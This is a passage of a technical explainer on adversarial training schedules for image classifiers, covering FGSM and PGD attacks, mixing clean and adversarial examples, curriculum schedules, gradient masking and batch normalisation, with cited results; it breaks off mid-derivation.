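# Adversarial training schedules: mixing clean and adversarial examples and changing attack strength during training

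## What adversarial training does and what it costs

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, to resist inputs that an attacker has altered. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples. For instance, an attacker might change a photograph of a cat so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier outputs "dog". As the model learns, a program repeatedly attacks it, and the model trains on the attacked inputs with their correct labels. Researchers regard this as the most effective practical defence against such attacks, but building the attacks usually takes more computation than the learning itself.

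The earliest versions trained on a mixture of adversarial and clean (unaltered) examples, according to the survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021). Later work dropped the clean examples. The method that became standard attacks every training input with the same strength from the first epoch (one run through the training data) to the last. A training schedule departs from that method by using a rule to set the share of clean examples, or the strength of the attack, at each point in training.

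### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard method its usual mathematical form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker adds the perturbation δ to the input. The condition under the "max" prevents any single pixel value from changing by more than the perturbation radius ε. Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, where the usual radius is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

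The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a permitted change to the input. The outer minimum represents the trainer's search for weights that keep this loss low. If a program could compute the inner maximum exactly, a small value for an input would guarantee that no permitted change to that input fools the model. No program can do this for a deep network, so every practical method replaces the maximum with the output of some attack, and the guarantee is only as good as the attack.

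### One step or many

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the signs, and moves every input value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

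Suppose a classifier multiplies its three inputs by the weights (3, −2, 1), adds the results, and assigns class +1 if the sum is positive and class −1 otherwise. The input x = (0.5, 0.6, 0.2) belongs to class +1. Its score is 1.5 − 1.2 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the classifier gets it right. This score corresponds to a probability of 0.62 for the correct class and a logistic loss of 0.47. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is about (−1.13, 0.76, −0.38), whose signs are (−, +, −). With ε = 0.1, FGSM therefore produces x′ = (0.4, 0.7, 0.1). The new score is 1.2 − 1.4 + 0.1 = −0.1, so the loss rises to 0.74 and the classifier picks the wrong class.

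No input changed by more than 0.1, but the score fell by 0.6, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of inputs, and Goodfellow and colleagues attributed classifiers' vulnerability to this growth. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255 the same attack on a linear classifier shifts the score by about 96 times the average absolute weight. In their test, a linear model told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Under FGSM with ε = 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1, its error rose to 99%.

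For a linear classifier FGSM finds the worst permitted input exactly. The loss of a deep network curves, however, and the gradient at x can be a poor guide to the loss at a distance ε away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the curvature by taking smaller steps and computing a new gradient after each. Training with K such steps, or PGD-K training, runs as follows for each batch of inputs:

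1. Draw a random starting perturbation δ, with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ and add α · sign(gradient) to δ, where α is a step size smaller than ε.
3. Project back into the permitted region by cutting any entry of δ above ε down to ε, and raising any entry below −ε to −ε.
4. Repeat the second and third operations until K steps are complete.
5. Update the model's weights with the gradient of the loss at x + δ.

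Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with a radius of 8, on pixel values from 0 to 255. Seven steps can cover a distance of 14, so projection is needed to keep the perturbation within the radius. Two arguments supported their choice of attack. First, when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not find much higher losses. Second, a classical result called Danskin's theorem implies that the weight gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid descent direction for the whole min-max problem. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither condition holds for a real network, but they observed that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

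### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and false robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the attack and the radius. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy at the same radius was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD-7 and 45.8% against PGD-20. The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy when trained only on clean images, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy as well as requiring more computation.

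Weak attacks overstate a model's robustness, so most recent work reports results on a common, demanding test called AutoAttack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it as a set of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that use different losses and shrink their own step size when progress stalls. The third, FAB, also uses the model's gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, only queries the model's outputs. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 published models and obtained a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases; for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. It has since become the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered more than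 120 defended models by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

Many of the inflated figures come from gradient masking, where a model's gradients carry no useful information for building an attack. Gradient-based attacks then fail even though damaging inputs exist within the permitted region. For example, Croce and Hein describe a CIFAR-10 model whose output scores were so large that the computed gradient rounded to zero in almost every coordinate, which left PGD without a useful gradient. Dividing all the scores by a constant made the attack work much better without changing any of the model's decisions.

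Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven depended on masking of this sort. They list several warning signs: one-step attacks do better than multi-step attacks, attacks without access to the model do better than attacks with full access, random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none, or a much larger ε does not raise the attack's success rate. They found no such masking in PGD adversarial training.

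Single-step training is more likely to produce a model that only appears robust. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that a flexible model can minimise the FGSM training loss either by becoming robust or by bending its loss surface so sharply around each training input that a single gradient gives no useful attack direction. The training loss is low in both cases, so a different attack is needed to distinguish them.

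Adversarial training also has two failures of its own that are both called overfitting but have little else in common. One of them, catastrophic overfitting, affects single-step training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) introduced the term in *Fast is better than free* for a sudden collapse in which robust accuracy against PGD falls to zero, even on the training data. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), a model trained with FGSM finished at 0.00% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for PGD-10 training. The collapse can take very few epochs, and clean accuracy can't be used to detect it. One of Wong and colleagues' collapsed models still classified 85% of clean images correctly.

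Robust overfitting develops more slowly and also affects multi-step training. Late in the run, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training data but falls on the test data. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 model with PGD. Its robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), and ended at 48.6%. Results can therefore differ by about eight percentage points depending on when training stops.

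### Counting passes

Training compute is naturally measured in passes, each consisting of one forward and one backward run through the network. Clean training needs one pass per example, for the weight update. Each attack step adds another because it needs a fresh gradient. PGD-K training, which uses K attack steps, therefore takes K + 1 passes per example in each epoch, or (K + 1)T over T epochs. Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) use this formula to budget their schedule in *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training*.

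Timings from Wong and colleagues closely fit the rule. They measured 25.36 seconds per epoch for FGSM training and 104.94 for PGD-7 on the same graphics card. "Free" adversarial training, which computes the input and weight gradients in a single pass, took 13.08 seconds. FGSM and PGD-7 therefore took 1.9 and 8.0 times as long as "free" training, close to the 2 and 8 that the rule predicts.

The rule fits less closely in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, by Gupta, Dube and Verma. Under the rule, training with PGD-10 should take 11 times as long as training on clean images, but here it took between six and seven times as long. Training a WideResNet-28x10, a large image network, for 155 epochs on CIFAR-10 took 2.2 hours with clean images and 14.7 hours with PGD-10. The smaller ResNet-50 took 1.1 and 6.8 hours.

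| Training | Passes per example | Measured time, one-pass training = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 2 | 1.9 (Wong and colleagues) |
| PGD-2 | 3 | no timing |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 8.0 (Wong and colleagues) |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 6.7 and 6.2 (Gupta and colleagues) |

The most likely explanation is that some passes take less time than others. An attack step needs only the gradient for the input, so software can skip the gradients for the weights, which a weight update needs. In a typical layer, the forward computation, the gradient passed back towards the input and the gradient for the weights each take about a third of the work. An attack step that skips the weight gradients therefore takes two thirds of a pass, and PGD-10 training takes about 7.7 passes instead of 11. Loading images and coordinating two graphics cards also take time that does not grow with K. This overhead is a larger share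 of clean training time, so it lowers the ratio further. A fixed overhead of one sixth of a pass per batch would bring the ratio to 6.7. This explanation is inferred from how such software generally works, and the two papers' code may differ in other ways.

So the pass count can overstate the time that attack steps add, by more than a third for the WideResNet. Raw hours are even more misleading for comparisons across papers. Wong and colleagues ran the original PGD-7 code of Mądry's group on their own machine and needed 1,456 seconds per epoch, about fourteen times their own figure for the same number of attack steps, because the network and the numerical precision differed. Passes are therefore the better measure for comparing schedules across papers, though measured time is a useful check when two schedules run on the same hardware.

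### What a schedule can change, and why anyone would

A schedule can vary four settings. The share of clean examples affects compute most directly, since a clean example takes one pass and a PGD-7 example takes eight. A run that spends half its epochs on each averages 4.5 passes per example. The number of steps K can grow during training, and a run that moves through K = 1 to 7 in equal stages averages five passes. The radius ε can grow too, but this doesn't change the compute, because a small perturbation takes as many gradient computations as a large one. Finally, the attack can stop at a different point for each example, for instance as soon as the model misclassifies it, and compute then depends on how many steps the attack needs.

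People usually describe all four kinds of schedule as moving from weak attacks to strong ones. Strength here means how close the attack comes to the worst permitted input, and K is only a rough proxy for it. Croce and Hein found that the loss under ordinary PGD levels off after a few iterations, so doubling K may add computation but very little strength.

One reason to use a schedule is to save computation. Gupta and colleagues trained a WideResNet with PGD-10 throughout, then tested the finished model on adversarial images built against its earlier states. It classified the images from the first epochs almost as well as clean ones. They concluded that early attacks contribute little to the final model and that the passes used to compute them are largely wasted. This conclusion goes slightly beyond the test result, because an attack that no longer fools the finished model may still have helped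 to train it. Settling the question would require a training run without the early attacks.

The other motive is to produce a better model than constant full-strength attacks do. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image to the same class, even though clean training would have produced an accurate classifier. Larger networks did not have this problem, so it is weak evidence about the models in common use. For those models, Bai and colleagues raise a milder concern. Strong attacks push training examples well across the decision boundary, among the clean examples of other classes, and a model trained only on such adversarial examples can overfit to them. Starting with weaker attacks might avoid this, and their survey credits such schedules with improving clean accuracy while preserving robustness.

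These motives require different evidence. A schedule meant to save computation succeeds if it matches constant training with fewer passes. A schedule meant to produce a better model has to beat constant training at the same number of passes. Higher clean accuracy alone is not enough to show this, because weakening the attack can raise clean accuracy while lowering robust accuracy.

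## Clean and adversarial examples in the same batch

The oldest schedules fix the share of clean examples before training starts and put both kinds of example in every batch, whereas some later ones alternate clean and attacked epochs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on each image in two forms, clean and attacked with FGSM, and took a weighted average of the two losses:

$$\tilde{L} = \alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big)$$

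The weight α sets how much the clean loss counts. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses 0.5 throughout, with no other value tried because the first guess worked well enough. In principle, the mixture takes no more passes than training on FGSM examples alone, since the backward pass on the clean image can supply both a weight gradient and the input gradient that FGSM needs.

They presented the method mainly as a way to improve accuracy on clean data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it cut one network's clean test error from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78%. The error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. A network trained with random noise instead, with ±ε added at random to each pixel, still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM images. These figures are now historical because they come from an easy dataset and measure resistance only to FGSM.

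### Half-clean batches on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, moved the method to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained Inception v3, a large image network of the time, on batches of 32 images. In each batch they replaced 16 images with attacked versions and left the other 16 clean. The loss was

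$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}} L(x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{\text{adversarial}} L(x'_i, y_i)\Big)$$

with m = 32 images in the batch, k = 16 of them adversarial, and λ = 0.3. Half of the images were therefore adversarial, but they carried only 4.8/20.8, or 23%, of the total weight.

Models trained at a single radius resisted attacks only at that radius, so Kurakin and his co-authors drew a new radius ε for every image. They drew it from the absolute value of a normal distribution with standard deviation 8, cut off at 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Small radii were more common than large ones, and the average was just under 6.

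Their attack was a variant of FGSM that takes one step of size ε towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, instead of away from the true class. They tested the trained model against this single-step attack and against two iterative attacks, which take up to 20 small steps.

| Test images | Standard training | Half-clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.4% | 77.6% |
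| Single-step, ε = 2 | 30.8% | 73.5% |
| Single-step, ε = 16 | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, towards least likely class, ε = 2 | 23.3% | 29.1% |
| Iterative, towards least likely class, ε = 16 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Iterative, away from true class, ε = 2 | 31.4% | 30.0% |
| Iterative, away from true class, ε = 16 | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The model lost 0.8 points of clean accuracy and became almost as accurate under the single-step attack as on clean images. It improved very little against the iterative attacks, one of which reduced its accuracy slightly more than the standard model's.

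Kurakin and colleagues also varied the number of adversarial images per batch. Raising it from 4 to 16, half the batch, increased accuracy under the single-step attack at ε = 16 from 65.8% to 75.4%. Raising it to 32, which left no clean images, added only 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy from 77.6% to 76.3%. Half-clean batches also take 1.5 passes per image instead of 2. Making half the batch adversarial was therefore a sensible choice in 2016, but the comparison used only single-step attacks, so it is weak evidence about robustness to stronger ones.

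### Label leaking

The choice of the least likely class followed from an odd result with ordinary FGSM. A model that trained on FGSM images classified 76.6% of clean test images correctly, but 87.0% of FGSM images at ε = 16. The attack was helping the model. Kurakin and colleagues named this effect label leaking and explained it by the way FGSM builds its images:

1. FGSM needs the true label to compute the loss, so the gradient depends on that label.
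2. The attack keeps only the signs of the gradient and adds them in one step, which leaves a simple and predictable pattern in the image.
3. During training, the network learns to infer the label from this pattern.
4. FGSM uses the true label again at test time and so adds the same clue to every test image.

A label has leaked if the model correctly classifies an adversarial image built with the true label but misclassifies one built without it. When re-examined, the MNIST model from 2014 had 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, too few to have attracted attention. The effect disappeared when the attack used the least likely class, and also with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. The accuracy figures are historical, but label leaking is still a risk in any evaluation that uses FGSM with true labels.

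The iterative attacks probably succeeded because of the sharply curved loss surface that Tramèr and colleagues described, which defeats a single-step attack but not one that recomputes the gradient at each step. Label leaking cannot explain the result, since the model in the table was trained on the version that does not leak. The clean half of the batch was probably not responsible either, since Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images alone and, at large ε, also found no robustness to PGD.

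Kurakin and colleagues tried training on iterative attacks as a remedy, but the models gained no robustness and lost a significant amount of clean accuracy. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

### Why the clean examples disappeared

Mądry and colleagues got multi-step training to work on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and they replaced every clean example with its attacked version. This follows from their min-max objective. The unaltered image (δ = 0) is a permitted input, so the worst-case loss is never lower than the clean loss. A model with a small worst-case loss therefore also has a small clean loss, and a separate clean term is unnecessary. Adding one would also take weight away from the worst-case loss, which the objective is meant to reduce.

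But bounding the clean loss doesn't maximize clean accuracy, and their CIFAR-10 network lost about eight points compared with clean training. Their main experiments also didn't vary the share of clean examples, so the case for removing them rested on theory.

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained ResNet-152, a 152-layer image network, on ImageNet with PGD-30 at a radius of 16/255. Their baseline gave equal weight to the clean and adversarial versions of every image. They then removed the clean images a fifth at a time while keeping all the adversarial ones. Their test attack pushed each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class. This is harder for an attacker than causing an error of any kind, so the results are not comparable with the CIFAR-10 figures.

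| Clean images per 100 adversarial images | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-10 | Under PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| 80 | 77.4% | 56.8% | 20.3% |
| 60 | 75.5% | 54.6% | 15.3% |
| 40 | 73.9% | 54.1% | 29.1% |
| 20 | 68.0% | 54.6% | 32.1% |
| 0 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |

Removing all the clean images almost doubled accuracy under PGD-2000 but lowered clean accuracy by 15.7 points. The gain was uneven, and robustness dipped when 60% of the clean images remained. The baseline had higher accuracy than the fully adversarial model on both clean images and PGD-10, so a researcher who stopped at ten steps would have drawn the opposite conclusion. Between 500 and 2,000 steps, the baseline's accuracy fell from 26.6% to 20.9%, while the fully adversarial model's accuracy barely changed.

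Clean images saved no computation here because they were added to the adversarial images in the batch. By the counting rule, the baseline takes 32 passes for each pair of images and fully adversarial training takes 31. The baseline also depended heavily on a long training attack. When PGD-5 replaced PGD-30 in training, the baseline's accuracy under PGD-2000 fell to 0.0%, compared with 35.9% for the model trained without clean images. Training without clean images at six passes per image therefore produced a more robust model than the baseline at 32 passes per pair, but its clean accuracy was 11 points lower.

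### Batch normalisation and separate statistics

Xie and Yuille traced the problem to batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel of the network's internal signals. During training, these layers subtract the channel's mean over the batch and divide by its standard deviation. At test time, they use running averages of these statistics instead.

Suppose a channel has mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, and mean 2 and variance 4 on adversarial ones. A batch with equal numbers of each then has mean 1 and variance 3.5. After normalisation, the clean values have mean −0.53 and standard deviation 0.53, while the adversarial values have mean 0.53 and standard deviation 1.07. Normalising the two groups in separate batches would give each mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the mixed batch, the next layer has to process two groups with different means and scales using the same weights.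 Xie and Yuille hypothesise that clean and adversarial images come from two different domains, and that the network fails to learn one representation for both.

To fix this, they kept two sets of normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for adversarial images, and shared all the other weights. With the adversarial set, the network reached 38.3% accuracy under PGD-2000 even though it had also trained on clean images. With the clean set, it reached 79.3% on clean images, slightly above the 78.9% of a network trained only on clean images.

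No single setting gives both results. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out that nothing tells the model at test time whether an image is clean or adversarial. A cautious user would therefore have to use the adversarial set for every image, which gives a clean accuracy of 64.4%. Compared with training on adversarial images alone, clean accuracy is 2.1 points higher and robustness is 0.9 points lower.

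Group normalisation did better. It computes its statistics within each image, so the mix of images in the batch doesn't affect them. A network with these layers and the full share of clean images scored 67.5% on clean images and 39.0% under PGD-2000. But Xie and Yuille list no group-normalised network trained without clean images, so the clean images may not be the reason for these scores.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. The 2022 paper reports different means and variances for clean and adversarial images, but these came from two separately trained networks, so some of the difference may be due to the networks' weights. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) argues that Xie and Yuille's visualisation of the statistics is flawed, and proposes that clean and adversarial images represent two tasks instead of two domains.

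The effect also doesn't appear in every setting. Xie and Yuille found that ordinary batch normalisation worked with mixed batches at a radius of 8/255, and they cite earlier work with the same result on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Most research on schedules uses CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so their large ImageNet effect is a poor guide to how clean examples affect training in that setting.

### Mixing loss terms instead of examples

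Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, kept the clean images but changed what the model learns from the attacked ones. They split robust error into two parts. One is the ordinary error on clean inputs. The other is boundary error, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a loss term for each:

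$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here f(x) is the model's output, a probability for each class, and D measures the difference between two such outputs. The original paper uses 1/λ where later work uses β.

The true label appears only in the first term of the TRADES loss. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 both before and after the attack. In a mixed batch, the clean and adversarial images each add a loss of 0.92. If the other probabilities also stay the same, the second TRADES term is zero because the output has not changed. TRADES therefore penalizes errors and instability separately, while a mixed batch counts a clean mistake twice. The TRADES attack also maximizes the change in output instead of the loss. It has to start from a little random noise,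 because the difference and its gradient are both zero at x. The update needs both the clean and adversarial images, so K attack steps require roughly K + 2 passes.

The coefficient β sets how heavily the loss penalizes differences between predictions on clean and adversarial examples. In tests with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% and raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 26.5% to 44.7%. Raising β from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by a further 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0 points. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) states that for β ≥ 1 the TRADES loss is never below the standard worst-case loss. This holds if D obeys the triangle inequality, which the commonly used Kullback–Leibler divergence does not.

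Zhang and colleagues also compared TRADES with the 2016 mixed loss on a larger network. The mixed loss with FGSM gave no defence against PGD, so they rebuilt it with a ten-step attack. It then reached 85.3% accuracy on clean examples and 45.9% under PGD-20. TRADES with β = 6 reached 84.9% and 56.6%, a gain of almost eleven points in robustness with little loss of clean accuracy. The standard PGD model scored 87.3% and 47.0%, but those figures came from an earlier evaluation, and its training setup may have differed. All of these scores are dated. PGD-20 is a weaker attack than AutoAttack, and even under AutoAttack, *VanillaBench* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 models with up to 64% robust accuracy.

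### Recent tests of the clean share

Researchers still give clean and adversarial examples equal weight, as in 2014. For example, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) does this with toy models. Two papers from 2026 vary the proportion of clean to adversarial examples.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes a method that leaves each training example clean with probability M/(M + N) and otherwise attacks it at one of N radii. On CIFAR-10, raising M from 1 to 2 increased clean accuracy from 92.1% to 92.8% for a ResNet-18 and from 94.2% to 94.6% for a WideResNet-28-10. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.5% to 44.9% for the ResNet-18 but fell from 48.3% to 46.6% for the WideResNet-28-10. These changes in robust accuracy are small and in opposite directions, so they may just be variation between runs. The paper recommends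 a moderate share of clean examples.

*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) reports the other test, which uses text. It compares five mixtures for ELECTRA-small, a language model with 14 million parameters, using passages with an added misleading sentence. A mixture of 80% clean and 20% adversarial examples worked best, raising the share of exactly correct answers on the misleading passages from 54.0% to 66.6%. Performance dropped sharply above 20% adversarial examples. The paper attributes this to the model's small size. Training a larger model on the same five mixtures could test that explanation.

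## Raising the number of attack steps

In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) tried a schedule that starts with clean images and adds attack steps as the model improves, whereas a fixed mixture of clean and adversarial examples uses the same attacks throughout training. They took the idea from curriculum learning, which trains a model on easy examples before hard ones. They argued that PGD training at constant strength overfits to the one strong attack it uses. In their own constant-strength run on CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked at about 45% before robust overfitting set in.

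### Lessons from PGD-0 to PGD-7

Their version of PGD starts at the clean image, without random noise, and takes k steps of size ε/k. PGD-0 therefore leaves the image clean, and PGD-1 is FGSM. PGD-7 takes seven steps of 8/7 on the 0–255 pixel scale, which together cover exactly the permitted distance of 8. Mądry and colleagues' seven steps could cover 14, so their attack could change direction and still reach the limit.

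Training proceeds in lessons:

1. In lesson l, train for one epoch on images attacked with PGD-l.
2. Attack a set of held-out validation images with each of PGD-0, PGD-1 and so on up to PGD-l. Count the share of images that the model classifies correctly every time.
3. Repeat until this share has not risen for ten epochs.
4. Restore the weights from the best epoch and begin lesson l + 1.

The last lesson used PGD-7 on CIFAR-10 and PGD-10 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. How long each lesson lasts depends on the model's progress, but the ten-epoch limit is set by hand.

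This basic schedule shortened training without making the model more robust. Cai and colleagues attributed the lack of improvement to forgetting. On SVHN, a ResNet-50 classified almost 100% of images correctly under PGD-6 and PGD-7 after lesson 7. By the end of lesson 9, its accuracy under PGD-6 had dropped below 10%. This is odd if PGD-9 is simply a stronger attack, because a model that withstands the worst permitted changes should withstand milder ones too. The network may instead have learned to recognise the pattern each attack leaves, as in label leaking. An attack without a random start would make such patterns easier to learn.

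Their remedy, batch mixing, keeps the earlier attacks in every batch. If A_i(x) is the image after PGD-i, the loss in lesson l is

$$\frac{1}{l+1}\sum_{i=0}^{l} L\big(\theta,\; A_i(x),\; y\big)$$

Each attack strength supplies an equal share of the batch. In lesson 7, an eighth of the images are clean, an eighth come from FGSM, and so on up to PGD-7. This takes 4.5 passes per image on average, compared with 8 for PGD-7 alone.

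The last component is quantization, which operates only at test time. It rounds each pixel value to 4 bits before the image enters the network, leaving 16 possible levels instead of 256. Cai and colleagues added it because models trained up to PGD-7 often failed against attacks with more steps.

### The ablation

They measured worst-case accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every attack on a list. The list contained PGD with 1 to 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner, and black-box attacks, which use no information about the model's weights. On CIFAR-10, the full method raised worst-case accuracy from 45.39% to 65.93% for a ResNet-50 and from 46.18% to 69.27% for a DenseNet-161, both large image networks. The ResNet-50's clean accuracy was 88.49%, compared with 94.31% after ordinary clean training.

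To find out which components mattered, they also trained the ResNet-50 with different combinations of them:

| Training | Without quantization | With quantization |
|---|---|---|
| Constant PGD | 45.39% | 46.27% |
| Batch mixing, no curriculum | 38.69% | 39.90% |
| Curriculum alone | 41.09% | 62.78% |
| Curriculum with batch mixing | 2.85% | 65.93% |

Without quantization, the curriculum is 4.3 points worse than constant PGD, and adding batch mixing to it destroys almost all robustness. Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2020) also conclude from these results in *SAT* that the curriculum is not effective alone. The pattern is the same for the DenseNet-161, with 41.40% for the curriculum alone and 1.20% after batch mixing. The improvement over constant training appears only when the curriculum and quantization are combined, so it is not evidence that raising the number of steps makes a network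 more robust.

Cai and colleagues explain the combination by arguing that rounding leaves fewer distinct adversarial images, so a strong attack often produces the same images as a weak one. In their account, training on the weak attack therefore already covers most of what the strong attack can produce.

But rounding still leaves an enormous number of distinct images. If the 16 levels are evenly spaced, they are 17 units apart on the 0–255 scale, and a change of up to 8 units can move most pixel values to one neighbouring level. With two possible levels for most of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the number of combinations has more than 800 digits. The explanation also does not make clear why constant PGD training gained only 0.9 points from the same rounding.

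### Could gradient masking explain the gain?

Gradient masking fits the ablation better. The model with curriculum and batch mixing classified 73.36% of images correctly under all of PGD-0 to PGD-7, the attacks used in its training, but only 2.85% under the full list of attacks. The constant-training baseline on SVHN showed a similar weakness at one stage, with 88% accuracy under PGD-10, 9% under PGD-50 and 5% under PGD-100, so Cai and colleagues used an earlier state of that model for their comparison.

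Rounding could hide this weakness by interfering with the gradients that the stronger attacks use. A rounding function is flat except where it jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and an attack that differentiates through it gets no direction to follow. An attack that leaves the rounding out of its calculation computes gradients for a different model from the one being tested.

Rounding can also erase small attack steps. A pixel value of 100 rounds to 102 until the attack lowers it by more than 6.5 units. PGD-100 moves each value by 0.08 units per step, so it needs 82 steps in the same direction to change the value the network receives. The rounded value then drops to 85. This change of 17 units is about twice the permitted ε, so an attack designed to account for the rounding might do considerable damage.

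Attacks commonly account for input rounding by applying it in the forward pass and ignoring it in the backward pass, which restores a usable gradient. None of the attacks Cai and colleagues list was designed for a model that rounds its inputs, though they acknowledge earlier findings, including those of Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, that quantization alone is easy to break. The black-box attacks provide some protection against gradient masking because they do not need the model's gradients, but attacks built on a substitute model are usually weaker than direct ones.

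Sitawarin and colleagues later reported that the method suffers from gradient obfuscation, another name for masking. They left the method out of their experiments partly because the rounding made it difficult to evaluate, and they did not give a corrected accuracy. Masking therefore probably accounts for much of the gain, although its exact share is unknown. The survey by Bai and colleagues lists 69.27% as the method's accuracy under PGD-7 without mentioning quantization, in the same table as results from models that do not round their inputs.

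### Why counting steps measures strength poorly

The curriculum also assumes that more steps make a stronger attack, but this depends on the step size. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examines a defence that combines several networks and had a reported accuracy of 48% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. Tripling the step size alone reduced this to 26%. Raising the number of steps then lowered it to 20% at 50 steps and 10% at 250. Further steps made no difference.

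More steps can even leave an attack at a lower loss. Suppose the loss is highest when one pixel value has changed by 4.5 units, and each step moves it by 2. Two steps bring the change to 4. A third takes it to 6, farther from the peak, and a fourth brings it back to 4. Because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, its steps do not shrink near a peak. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven different step sizes. At every size, its loss tended to level off below the loss that their adaptive attack reached.

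Extra steps may add very little once the training attack is adequate. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, trained models on CIFAR-10 with 10 to 40 steps of size ε/6 and found almost the same robustness each time. Twelve steps of that size can cross the whole permitted range from −ε to ε. When they fixed the number of steps at 20 and varied the step size, the results differed more, and ε/2 and ε/4 worked best.

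The number of steps also doesn't account for differences between images. Seven steps might reach a peak of the loss for one image but stop far from a peak for another. Wang and colleagues wanted a measure that could be computed for each image, so that a schedule could control attack strength directly.

### The first-order stationary condition

Their measure estimates how much more loss an attack could still gain. Let x⁰ be the clean image, xᵏ the image after k steps, and g the gradient of the loss at xᵏ. If the loss were a straight line from xᵏ onwards, moving to another permitted image x would raise it by the inner product of x − xᵏ and g. The first-order stationary condition is the largest such gain:

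$$c(x^k) = \max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \langle x - x^k,\; g\rangle$$

To solve the maximum, write x − xᵏ as (x − x⁰) − (xᵏ − x⁰). The second part does not depend on x, so it comes out of the maximum:

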